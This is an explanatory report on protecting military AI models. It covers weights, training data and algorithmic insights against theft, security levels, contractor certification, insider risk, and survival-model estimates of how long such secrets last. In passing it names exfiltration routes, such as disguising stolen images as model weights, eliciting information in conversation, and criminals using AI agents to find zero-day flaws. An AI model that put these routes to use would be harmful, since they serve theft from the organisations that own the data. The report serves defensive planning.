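Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants leading AI companies to have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Their standard starts with the measures that take longest, such as shielded buildings and specialized chips. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A defense ministry has an advantage because it already has guarded buildings and security clearances, but many of the insiders who stole weapons secrets had clearances.

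The 2028 goal implies that AI companies have not met it yet. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it designed them to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but explicitly excluded the most sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company. That is closest to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as a model's dangerous abilities grow. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. An armed force that builds a tool on a commercial model depends on the security of the company that trained the model, however well it protects its own building.

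### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

An engineer can run a model without seeing its weights, but can't use a method without knowing it. RAND gave this as one reason to protect weights first. Many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five levels to algorithmic insights in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. They list 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out in conversation and recruiting former employees. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, because these methods depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, including employees who talk too much at a conference.

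Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model at once, but a stolen training method could improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) reports that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.

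The main defense that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is the division of access among staff, or **compartmentalization**. It gets stricter at each level:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the organization writes down its compartments, keeps a list of who belongs to each and monitors what passes between them.
- At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one can't open files in another.
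- At level 5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers. Staff may also have to live on site and accept limits on travel.

A target-recognition program would probably benefit most from keeping its weights separate from its list of known failures, since either one alone helps an attacker.

### Training data in many hands

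Training data is hard to guard because part of its value comes from sharing it. A company that wants to build a detector needs thousands of examples, and an ally that wants to learn from a war needs recordings from it. If 100 companies each kept a copy, and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 63%.

Under Ukraine's arrangement, British firms train models inside a secure perimeter and can't download the footage, so there is one copy instead of those 100. That is a large improvement if Ukraine guards the remaining copy well, though each safeguard still leaves a gap.

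| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure perimeter without downloads | bulk copying by a partner company | an intruder or dishonest administrator inside the perimeter |
| Screening companies for Russian ties | front companies | a spy who works for an approved company |
| Removing identifying details | finding units and positions | learning which vehicles, seasons and angles the data covers |
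| Delayed release | using footage to plan current attacks | attacks on models that companies train on it later |

The trained models also have to leave the perimeter. A company that takes out one 140-megabyte model a week removes about 7 gigabytes a year. By disguising images as weights, a dishonest engineer could smuggle out between 7,000 and 36,000 frames a year, depending on their size. That is under 1% of Ukraine's 5 million labeled frames, but enough to show an expert what the collection looks like. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running each model to check that it works before releasing it, though a large file could hold both a working detector and some stolen images.

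A breach at one supplier can also affect many customers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US AI companies, and Toner told senators that much of it could probably help train advanced models. Four terabytes is within the estimated size of Ukraine's labeled frames, so thieves can move a collection that large. Mercor's data was commercial, and a military labeling firm may have better defenses, but the firm would be just as attractive a target.

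The hardest part to protect depends on the system. For a planning tool that never leaves a headquarters, the training data is probably the most exposed, because labelers, contractors and allies handle it. For a cheap drone, the enemy may get the weights before any other part, by recovering a wreck.

### The rules for contractors

Contractors hold much of this material, and similar companies have lost F-35 and C-17 files. The Pentagon checks their networks mainly through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Level 1 covers basic precautions. Level 2 requires the 110 measures in NIST 800-171, and Level 3 adds measures against more capable attackers. The Pentagon began phasing in the program on November 10, 2025, mostly by asking contractors to assess themselves. Independent assessors were to start checking many of those that hold controlled unclassified information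 a year later.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, and gave a task force 60 days to review the program (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials feared that the cost, which they estimated at more than $7 billion for small businesses, would drive companies out of defense work (SC Media, 2026, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*). They said they did not intend to weaken security. Self-assessments and the existing duties to protect data remained in force (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*), and this was still the case on August 31 (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*).

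The suspension left the rules in place but removed the independent check on whether companies follow them, and companies do misreport their compliance. In 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle Justice Department allegations. It had reported a compliance score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later put the true score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

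Surveys of contractors give mixed results. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two surveys published by security companies in August found contractors more confident than before but less able to prove their compliance. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, which found that most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. All three companies sell related products or services, and contractors who answer such surveys probably care more about security than those who don't.

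Congress has started to write security rules specifically for AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering weights, source code and training data as well as finished software. The framework has to deal with theft, tampering and insiders, and build on existing programs such as CMMC. The Pentagon suspended part of CMMC seven months after the act became law.

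The technical guidance was also at an early stage. NIST proposed security controls for AI systems in August 2025. In February 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI, the broad category that includes target detectors.

### Classified networks, audits and an Army prototype

The Pentagon's main classified networks are SIPRNet, for Secret work, and JWICS, for Top Secret work. The department also rents commercial cloud computing that meets its requirements for Secret data, known as Impact Level 6. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on top of Impact Level 6. They evidently think the rules for Secret data are a good start but wouldn't stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

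A classified network protects a model only while the model stays on it and the owner controls what users can open. In 2025 the Army had trouble controlling access in its Next Generation Command and Control prototype, which uses software from Anduril, Palantir and other companies to connect soldiers, sensors and weapons. In a September memo, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, called the prototype very high risk. Any authorized user could reach all of its applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the Army could not see what users were doing. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code.

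After the memo became public in October, the Army said it had been working through the problems, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated state of the system. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Prototypes often have weak security, and the memo shows that someone was checking, but a weakly secured prototype that uses real data exposes that data from the first day. An insider who joined during those months could have copied material from many units at once.

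Auditors have found similar faults for years. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems they examined between 2012 and 2017. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general summarized five audits of contractors' networks and found recurring problems, including weak passwords and known but unfixed flaws. These faults involve the most basic protections in RAND's framework, and many of them would keep a network or weapon system from meeting SL2.

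### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the first two security levels, noticeable friction at the third, and changes to how an organization works at the fourth and fifth. Their experts mostly accepted the need for strong security and its cost, but disagreed about whether a given secret justified it. Those from intelligence agencies considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

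For a target-recognition program, the most serious drawback may be slower updates. In the enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues describe, engineers can't write and run code interactively, and all software must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. If a team needs four weeks to collect new footage, retrain a detector and test it, and security reviews add two more, it would release about nine versions a year instead of thirteen. The longer gaps would give enemies more time to change their camouflage and keep a stolen version useful for longer. Past a certain point, slower updates could help the enemy more than the extra secrecy hurts them.

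Compartments make testing harder too. Testers who find that a detector misses trucks in snow need to know whether the training data includes any snowy scenes, what the engineers tried and whether an earlier version did better. If each answer is in a different compartment, they may report the failure without finding the cause. A program could give a few senior testers access to everything, but a foreign service would then try to recruit those people first.

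Sharing models with allies also makes theft harder to prevent. NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven software in 2025, and members of a coalition need to see the same targets. The United States can give each ally a copy of a model, which adds places it could be stolen from, or run the model in one place and connect the allies to it, which adds outside connections. It can also withhold the model and leave allied units with worse tools. The choice matters less for a tool built largely on public software than for a detector trained on secret radar recordings.

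### Spies and private companies

Security measures also work better when someone warns companies that a foreign service is interested in them. In the United States that is mainly the job of the FBI and the intelligence agencies, and several former officials told Congress in 2026 that these agencies had fallen behind. At a House hearing on July 21, H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place people in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had issued detailed counterintelligence directives for quantum computing but had no equivalent framework for AI. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) referred to "significant gaps" in federal counterintelligence when it announced a hearing on what the states were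 doing to fill them.

Feith told the same committee that when a prototype suddenly works, a firm that few officials had heard of six months earlier can hold something a foreign intelligence service wants. He said the government has no systematic way to recognize that moment and often finds out only when the company wins a defense contract or suffers a break-in. He proposed offering such firms threat warnings, a named contact and voluntary security assessments, with stricter duties once they receive government secrets. Labeling firms and small developers of target-recognition software seem to fit his description well, although the Pentagon already knows about the ones with military contracts.

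Some evidence suggests that the agencies had not neglected the problem altogether. Days before the July 15 hearing, the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). More arrests could mean better detection, more spying or a change in priorities, and the total doesn't show how many of the cases involved private technology firms.

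Others warned against relying too heavily on secrecy. Toner called it a mistake to assume that China's progress in AI rests only on theft, because Chinese researchers also innovate. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing recorded in *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), subcommittee chairman Darrell Issa warned that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets would help foreign rivals. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Hank Johnson, replied that innovation thrives on openness. Both were talking about commercial AI, where publishing research attracts talent and speeds up progress. A military gains much less from publishing its detector's failures, but it still needs outsiders to find them.

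For sensitive commercial information, Toner suggested letting independent auditors work inside a company's facilities under a confidentiality agreement. Ukraine's perimeter also brings people to the data. A military could test its models with allied experts in the same way, and search the experts for drives and phones when they leave.

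## How many years of secrecy should a planner assume?

Guards, searches and isolated networks lower the chance of theft but never remove it, so anyone who plans to rely on a military AI system in a war needs an estimate of how long its secrets will last. Scientists and officials have offered such estimates since at least 1970, ranging from under a year to several decades. These estimates are easier to compare in a common unit.

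### A rate of theft

The **hazard rate**, written λ, is the chance per year that someone steals a secret that is still safe. If λ stays constant, the chance that the secret survives t years is

exp(−λt)

The median life, after which half of such secrets would no longer be secret, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. For an illustrative λ of 0.3 per year, that is 2.3 years.

The median is a poor planning figure because there is a 50% chance that the enemy has the secret by then. A planner who wants an 80% chance that the secret is still safe can count on only 0.22 / λ years, about a third of the median. If λ is 0.3, that is about nine months.

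Rates for separate routes add up. If hackers account for 0.15 and insiders for another 0.15, the total is 0.3, and a perfect network defense would only double the median life. Each extra contractor or ally with a copy adds to the total.

### Guesses since 1970

A Defense Science Board task force (1970) led by the physicist Frederick Seitz guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. It wrote that for vital information, "one should not rely on effective secrecy for more than one year".

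An average life of five years means a λ of 0.2 per year. At that rate a secret has an 82% chance of surviving one year and a 37% chance of surviving five. The two figures are therefore consistent, since five years is the average life and one year is roughly the period a careful planner can trust. In its summary, the task force was more pessimistic and called it unlikely that classified information would stay secure for as long as five years.

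The members had long experience of weapons research, but they published no data behind the guess. They considered independent discovery as well as espionage, noting that Britain and China both developed hydrogen weapons fairly quickly despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Independent discovery hardly matters for a model's weights, because another team would never arrive at the same numbers, but it matters much more for algorithmic insights.

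Some of the task force's advice applies well to AI models. It warned that a technical lead is temporary "unless each advance is followed by another", and that frequent changes in the pattern of operations protect a plan best. It also wanted officials to concentrate on hiding a weapon's weaknesses once it was in service. For a target-recognition model, that would mean hiding the test results.

Peter Swire, who served on President Obama's review group on surveillance, argued in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* in 2015 that secrets were becoming shorter-lived. Intelligence agencies once kept many secrets for 25 years or more, and he asked readers to consider what would follow if important ones came out within months or a few years. He gave three reasons for the change. Computers make leaks easy to publish and small clues easy to combine. Many of the technical workers the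 agencies need distrust secrecy, and contractors have replaced lifelong employees. Modern spying also means breaking into the same devices and networks that ordinary people use, which leaves traces and gives insiders more reason to object.

In the survival model, the half-life is the median life, so a fall from 25 years to two would raise λ from about 0.03 to 0.35. Swire gave examples of the decline but did not measure it. He was also writing about public exposure rather than secret theft. An enemy can hold a radar design for a decade without the public hearing of it, and a whistleblower's motives don't apply to an engineer who sells drawings. Swire's points about contractors and networks therefore apply to theft better than his point about conscience does.

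### Counting the people who know

A planner can also estimate the risk from the number of people who know the secret. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to a study of US secrecy rules, gives the simplest version. The chance of a deliberate betrayal is k × N, where N is the number of people who know and k is the chance that any one of them is a spy. The appendix estimates k at about 1 in 100,000 from publicly reported cases, with a possible error of a factor of ten.

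For the F-35's 6,000 engineers, the formula gives a 6% chance that at least one is a spy, with a stated error range of 0.6% to 60%. Because k is estimated from spies who were caught, it is more likely too low than too high. The formula doesn't include time, so it can't be converted into a λ. The appendix assumes that careless people outnumber disloyal ones by ten or a hundred to one, though a careless remark harms a program only if it reaches someone who passes it on.

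The physicist David Robert Grimes added time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. If each of N people has a chance p of giving the secret away in a year, then the yearly rate of exposure and the chance of exposure within t years are

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

He estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed, and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

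| Scandal | People, at most | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value, which favors the conspirators. At that value, a group can have at most about 2,500 members if it wants to keep the chance of exposure below 5% for five years, or about 500 members for 25 years.

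For the F-35's 6,000 engineers, the low value gives a median life of 29 years and the high value 11 months. Both estimates come from the same method and the same three cases, so a planner can't learn much from the method about a particular weapon.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, disputes Grimes's estimate. Grimes could use only exposed conspiracies, and nobody knows how many remain secret. The three cases also have little in common. Researchers openly published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, while Edward Snowden had to take extraordinary risks. Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions, when far fewer people were in a position to know. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three cases were not conspirators.

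Counting too many people makes p too low, while counting only exposed cases makes it too high. Grimes acknowledged the second problem but thought his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed it.

Grimes's mathematics drew criticism too. One reader, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), pointed out that statisticians had published survival models with changing rates in 1972. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, conceded that his equation was wrong when the number of people who know the secret changes, and replaced φt with the sum of φ over time. He let his conclusions stand because they assumed a constant number. The corrected formula is a standard survival model, useful for secrets whose risk of exposure rises or falls. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, starts from the corrected formula.

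A remaining flaw is that the median life can never fall below about eight months, however many people know the secret, because φ can never exceed 1. This minimum doesn't matter for small groups, but it is unrealistic for something like a drone that thousands of soldiers carry to the front.

### Two years against a top-priority operation

In an online discussion of AI security, one participant defined "state-proof" security, roughly RAND's SL5, as a level at which even one of China's three most important hacking operations of the year would probably fail to steal a model's weights within two years, and put the chance of failure at 80% to 90%. That implies a λ between 0.05 and 0.11 per year and a median life of 6 to 13 years.

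Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures could protect a file in use that well, short of never creating the file. This participant also thought nobody would adopt the isolation and supply-chain rules that SL5 requires. Clients in past jobs had refused the necessary measure, put in a weak substitute and treated it as equivalent.

Neither side had data, and RAND's own experts had split in much the same way. The second argument is more useful to a planner, who needs the λ for a building as it is actually run. A λ of 0.05 may be possible in a building where everyone follows every rule, but the Army's command prototype let any authorized user open everything.

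| Secret and source of the estimate | λ per year | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly controlled defense information, 1970 guess | 0.2 | 3.5 years |
| Cold War intelligence, if the half-life was 25 years | 0.03 | 25 years |
| Recent intelligence, if the half-life is 2 years | 0.35 | 2 years |
| A secret that 6,000 people know, lowest leak rate | 0.02 | 29 years |
| A secret that 6,000 people know, highest leak rate | 0.8 | 11 months |
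| Weights at SL5, the optimist's view | 0.05 to 0.11 | 6 to 13 years |

### Replacing a model before the enemy can use it

A stolen drawing of an aircraft wing stays useful for as long as the aircraft flies, but an AI model can change every few months. When a model changes that often, the planner cares less about whether a theft ever happens than about whether the enemy has the version now in service.

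Suppose the owner replaces the model every T years, and that each replacement cuts the thief off. The chance that the enemy already has a version of age t is 1 − exp(−λt). Averaged over the version's life, this gives the exposed share:

1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

With λ at 0.3, the share is about 25% for a model replaced every two years and 4% for one replaced every three months. When the replacement interval T is short, the share is close to λT / 2, so halving the interval roughly halves the share.

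The formula assumes that an attack comes on a random day, but an aggressor can choose when to attack. Replacing a model more often does not make thefts rarer, and over two years there is still a 45% chance that the enemy gets at least one version. An aggressor could wait until it has one, then attack in the weeks before the next release.

A thief would need to use the stolen weights quickly. If turning them into nets and paint takes three months, a version that lasts three months is never exposed in practice, and a two-year version is exposed for 19% of its life instead of 25%.

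The new version also has to be different enough from the old one. Some attacks survive retraining, especially when the owner keeps the same public backbone. Suppose an army retrains its detector every month but changes the backbone every two years. Its exposed share is about 1% for attacks that retraining defeats, but 25% for attacks aimed at the backbone, because the relevant interval for those is two years.

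### When the thief stays inside

The bigger problem is a thief who keeps access and collects each new version. How much this matters depends on how long intruders stay, for which fairly good current data exist.

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates computer break-ins, spent more than 500,000 hours on cases in 2025. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median **dwell time**, from break-in to discovery, was 14 days across all cases but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who got jobs under false identities. Intrusions with a tool called BRICKSTORM lasted nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median, from 11 days to 14, largely to long-term espionage and the North Korean workers.

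Spies often hide on routers and other network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Many companies also delete their activity logs after 90 days, so a company that discovers a 400-day intrusion may be unable to work out when it began or what the intruder took early on.

Defense companies are a main target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* describes a "relentless barrage" of operations against the sector. According to SecurityWeek, the group found that Chinese operations account for the largest volume of espionage and often remain inside aerospace and defense firms for long periods.

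Some intrusions last far longer than the medians. SecurityBrief US reports that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was in US critical infrastructure for more than five years before the public learned of it. Another group, Salt Typhoon, spent nine months in a US Army National Guard network collecting network diagrams and administrators' passwords.

In 2026 the security company Sygnia described an intrusion it called Operation Highland. The earliest traces dated from 2016, according to SecurityBrief US, so the intruders had spent nearly ten years on an internal network they had no direct path into. Because they had altered the software that checks logins, changing passwords and ending sessions did little good (The Hacker News, 2026). The same group, Velvet Ant, has repeatedly moved to less closely watched equipment after defenders found one of its hiding places.

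These stays can go into the model. Let D be the average length of a stay in years. An intruder is then inside for a share λD / (1 + λD) of the time. The current version is safe only if nobody was inside when the owner released it and nobody has broken in since, so the exposed share becomes

1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT(1 + λD))

The table uses a λ of 0.3. The stays match the espionage median, the BRICKSTORM cases and Volt Typhoon.

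| Average stay after a break-in | New version every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, no lasting access | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| 4 months | 32% | 21% | 12% |
| 13 months | 43% | 35% | 27% |
| 5 years | 70% | 65% | 61% |

If a thief stays for five years, updating eight times as often lowers the exposure only from 70% to 61%. Frequent updates help much more against a thief who leaves. The owner of a frequently updated model would probably gain more by finding intruders sooner than by updating even more often. Doing both would mean building each new version on clean machines that share no logins with the old ones.

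### Why the known thefts mislead

Dwell times don't give λ because they measure how long an intruder stays, not how often one gets in. The record of stolen programs, the obvious source for λ, is a bad sample in two ways.

The three aircraft programs had about 52 program-years of secrecy in total between the start of main development and the first dated theft, which gives a λ of about 0.06 thefts per program-year. But hackers could hardly have reached the files in the 1980s. Counting only from 2000, when contractors' files were more likely to be within reach, leaves about 25 program-years and a λ of about 0.12. The choice of 2000 is arbitrary, and a different starting year would change the estimate considerably.

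These programs also stand out because somebody stole from them, and programs that lost nothing don't make the news, which biases this estimate of theft risk upward. But the dates are the latest possible ones, and earlier thefts may remain undiscovered, which biases it downward.

Undiscovered thefts can make the estimated theft rate much too low. If 40 of 100 programs are known to have lost their secrets over five years, and there were no other thefts, λ is about 0.10 per year. If owners found only half the thefts, 80 programs lost their secrets and λ is about 0.32. Missing half the thefts hides about two-thirds of the risk because λ depends on the share of programs still intact, which is 20% instead of 60%.

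Mandiant's dwell times have the same weakness as the figures on insider careers, since the best-hidden intruders are missing from them.

### Secrets that seem to have held

Not every secret leaks quickly. *Security Classification of Information* quotes Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War and rejected the idea that no secret lasts. His example was the detection of submarines by sound pulses, now called active sonar. The United States had worked on it for years before the war and, in his view, had kept it secret well. Bush was defending a system he had helped to run, so his claim isn't proof.

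The F-117 stealth aircraft, a more recent example, first flew in 1981, and the US Air Force admitted that it existed in 1988. Testor sold a model kit of the rumored stealth fighter in 1986 with smooth, curved surfaces, but the real aircraft was made of flat panels. There is no well-known case of a spy or hacker stealing its design. An enemy first got hold of an F-117 by shooting one down in 1999, nearly 18 years after the first flight.

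A secret has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 18 years at a λ of 0.3, and about a 17% chance at 0.1. So the F-117's λ was probably well below 0.3, unless the Soviet Union had the design and never showed it. But the F-117 is a poor guide to a model that many companies help to train, because the program was small, it predated contractors putting design files on networks, and it was picked as an example because its secrecy lasted.

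The F-35's flight software, which the program kept off the internet, may be another. These cases suggest that λ varies widely between programs, which can make an average misleading. Suppose half of all programs have a λ of 0.6 and half have 0.05. After ten years, about 30% of the secrets would survive, almost all in the well-protected half. The average rate of 0.325 would predict only 4%. A planner should therefore ask which kind of program this one is, but its track record gives only weak clues, since an undiscovered theft looks the same as no theft.

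### How AI-run hacking changes the rate

Hackers now use AI for part of the work of breaking in. In June 2026, Sandra Joyce told a House subcommittee that Google's threat researchers had seen criminals use an AI model to find and exploit a **zero-day**, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google worked with the maker to fix it before the criminals could use it widely. It was then the only confirmed case, but Joyce expected that states were already using others.

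Other examples involved states more directly. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against Asian technology firms, and the agents mapped the targets and switched between tools with little human direction. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of prompts to analyze exploits, giving it more exploits than people could easily manage by hand. At the same hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in a widely used hacking benchmark. He argued that this followed a long-running trend and was not a sudden jump.

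Joyce thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws, and Google's CodeMender agent writes and tests fixes. But Kutscher estimates that in 2025 hackers exploited flaws on average about seven days before a fix existed. Google sells security products, so it has a financial interest in both the warnings and the fixes.

AI had only a small effect on break-ins in 2025. Kutscher found that the vast majority of successful ones still came from ordinary human and organizational failures. Better AI would also make these failures easier to find. Attackers who would not have used a month of a skilled hacker's time on a small labeling company may target it if an AI agent can do the work in an afternoon.

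If hackers again account for half of a λ of 0.3, an AI that tripled their success would raise λ to 0.6 and cut the median life from 2.3 years to 1.2. If AI defense instead halved their success, λ would fall to 0.225 and the median life would rise to 3.1 years. Extending it much further would require an enormous improvement in AI defense, because that defense does not reduce the insiders' share of λ.

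The rate could also rise first and then fall. With two years at the higher rate and two at the lower, a secret has a 19% chance of surviving four years, compared with 30% at a steady rate of 0.3. Planners who expect the defense to win eventually still face the higher rate until then, and better defenses later can't undo earlier thefts.

An AI agent could also sort a file listing like the one Su Bin marked up in minutes, which would shorten the time to use and reduce the protection that sheer volume gives to training data. AI monitoring could shorten intruders' stays. At a λ of 0.3 with a new version every three months, cutting the average stay from 13 months to four would lower the exposed share from 27% to 12%. AI makes no difference when an enemy recovers a drone from a field.

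### Ranges for the architecture, training data and weights

The ranges below are judgments, not calculations from data. They assume that a capable state is actively trying to get the part. Years count from when the part first exists, except for the drone, where they count from its first use in combat. Each figure in the last column is about a third of the median.

| Part | Median life as a secret | Period with an 80% chance of safety |
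|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 months to 2 years | 2 to 8 months |
| Training data, a useful sample | 1 to 4 years | 4 to 15 months |
| Weights of a small detector, before combat | 2 to 6 years | 8 months to 2 years |
| Weights of a detector on a cheap drone, in combat | 1 to 6 months | 10 days to 2 months |
| Weights of a planning tool on a classified network | 4 to 15 years | 15 months to 5 years |

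Off the battlefield, the architecture stays secret for the shortest time because many people know it and it is easy to pass on. An unusual design kept off public networks might stay secret for more than two years.

For training data, the range is a little below the five or six years that the F-35's files stayed secret, because more outside companies handle the data and a thief needs only a sample. The upper end applies to data kept inside one closed perimeter. If dozens of firms hold copies, even one year may be optimistic.

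A small detector's weights should stay secret longer before combat, since fewer people need them and no owner is publicly known to have had a military model stolen. The middle of the range is close to the 1970 guess. The record of no known thefts is too short to justify a higher figure.

In combat, capture becomes the main threat to secrecy, as it did with the Molniya within four months. If the median time to capture were three months, the enemy would hold the current version on about 28% of days if the owner replaced it every three months, and about 11% if the owner did so monthly. These figures assume the enemy can read or run the weights on a recovered board, which encryption may delay.

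The planning tool has the widest range of estimates because its secrecy depends so much on the building and the people in it. The top end roughly matches an optimistic estimate for SL5, and the bottom end fits a classified network with ordinary faults. Neither end applies to a tool built on a public or commercial model, because its secrecy depends on others.

A confirmed theft of military model weights from a contractor, with known dates, would change these figures more than general warnings would. Evidence from the thief's side, like Su Bin's e-mails, would be even more useful. For the planning tool, a long test in which skilled attackers failed to get the weights out of a real SL5 building would justify the upper end of the range.

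Changes in dwell time will be harder to interpret. If the espionage median fell from 122 days to 30, defenders might have become faster, which would be good for a model that changes every quarter. But AI might instead have let intruders finish and leave within a month, which could mean that λ had risen.
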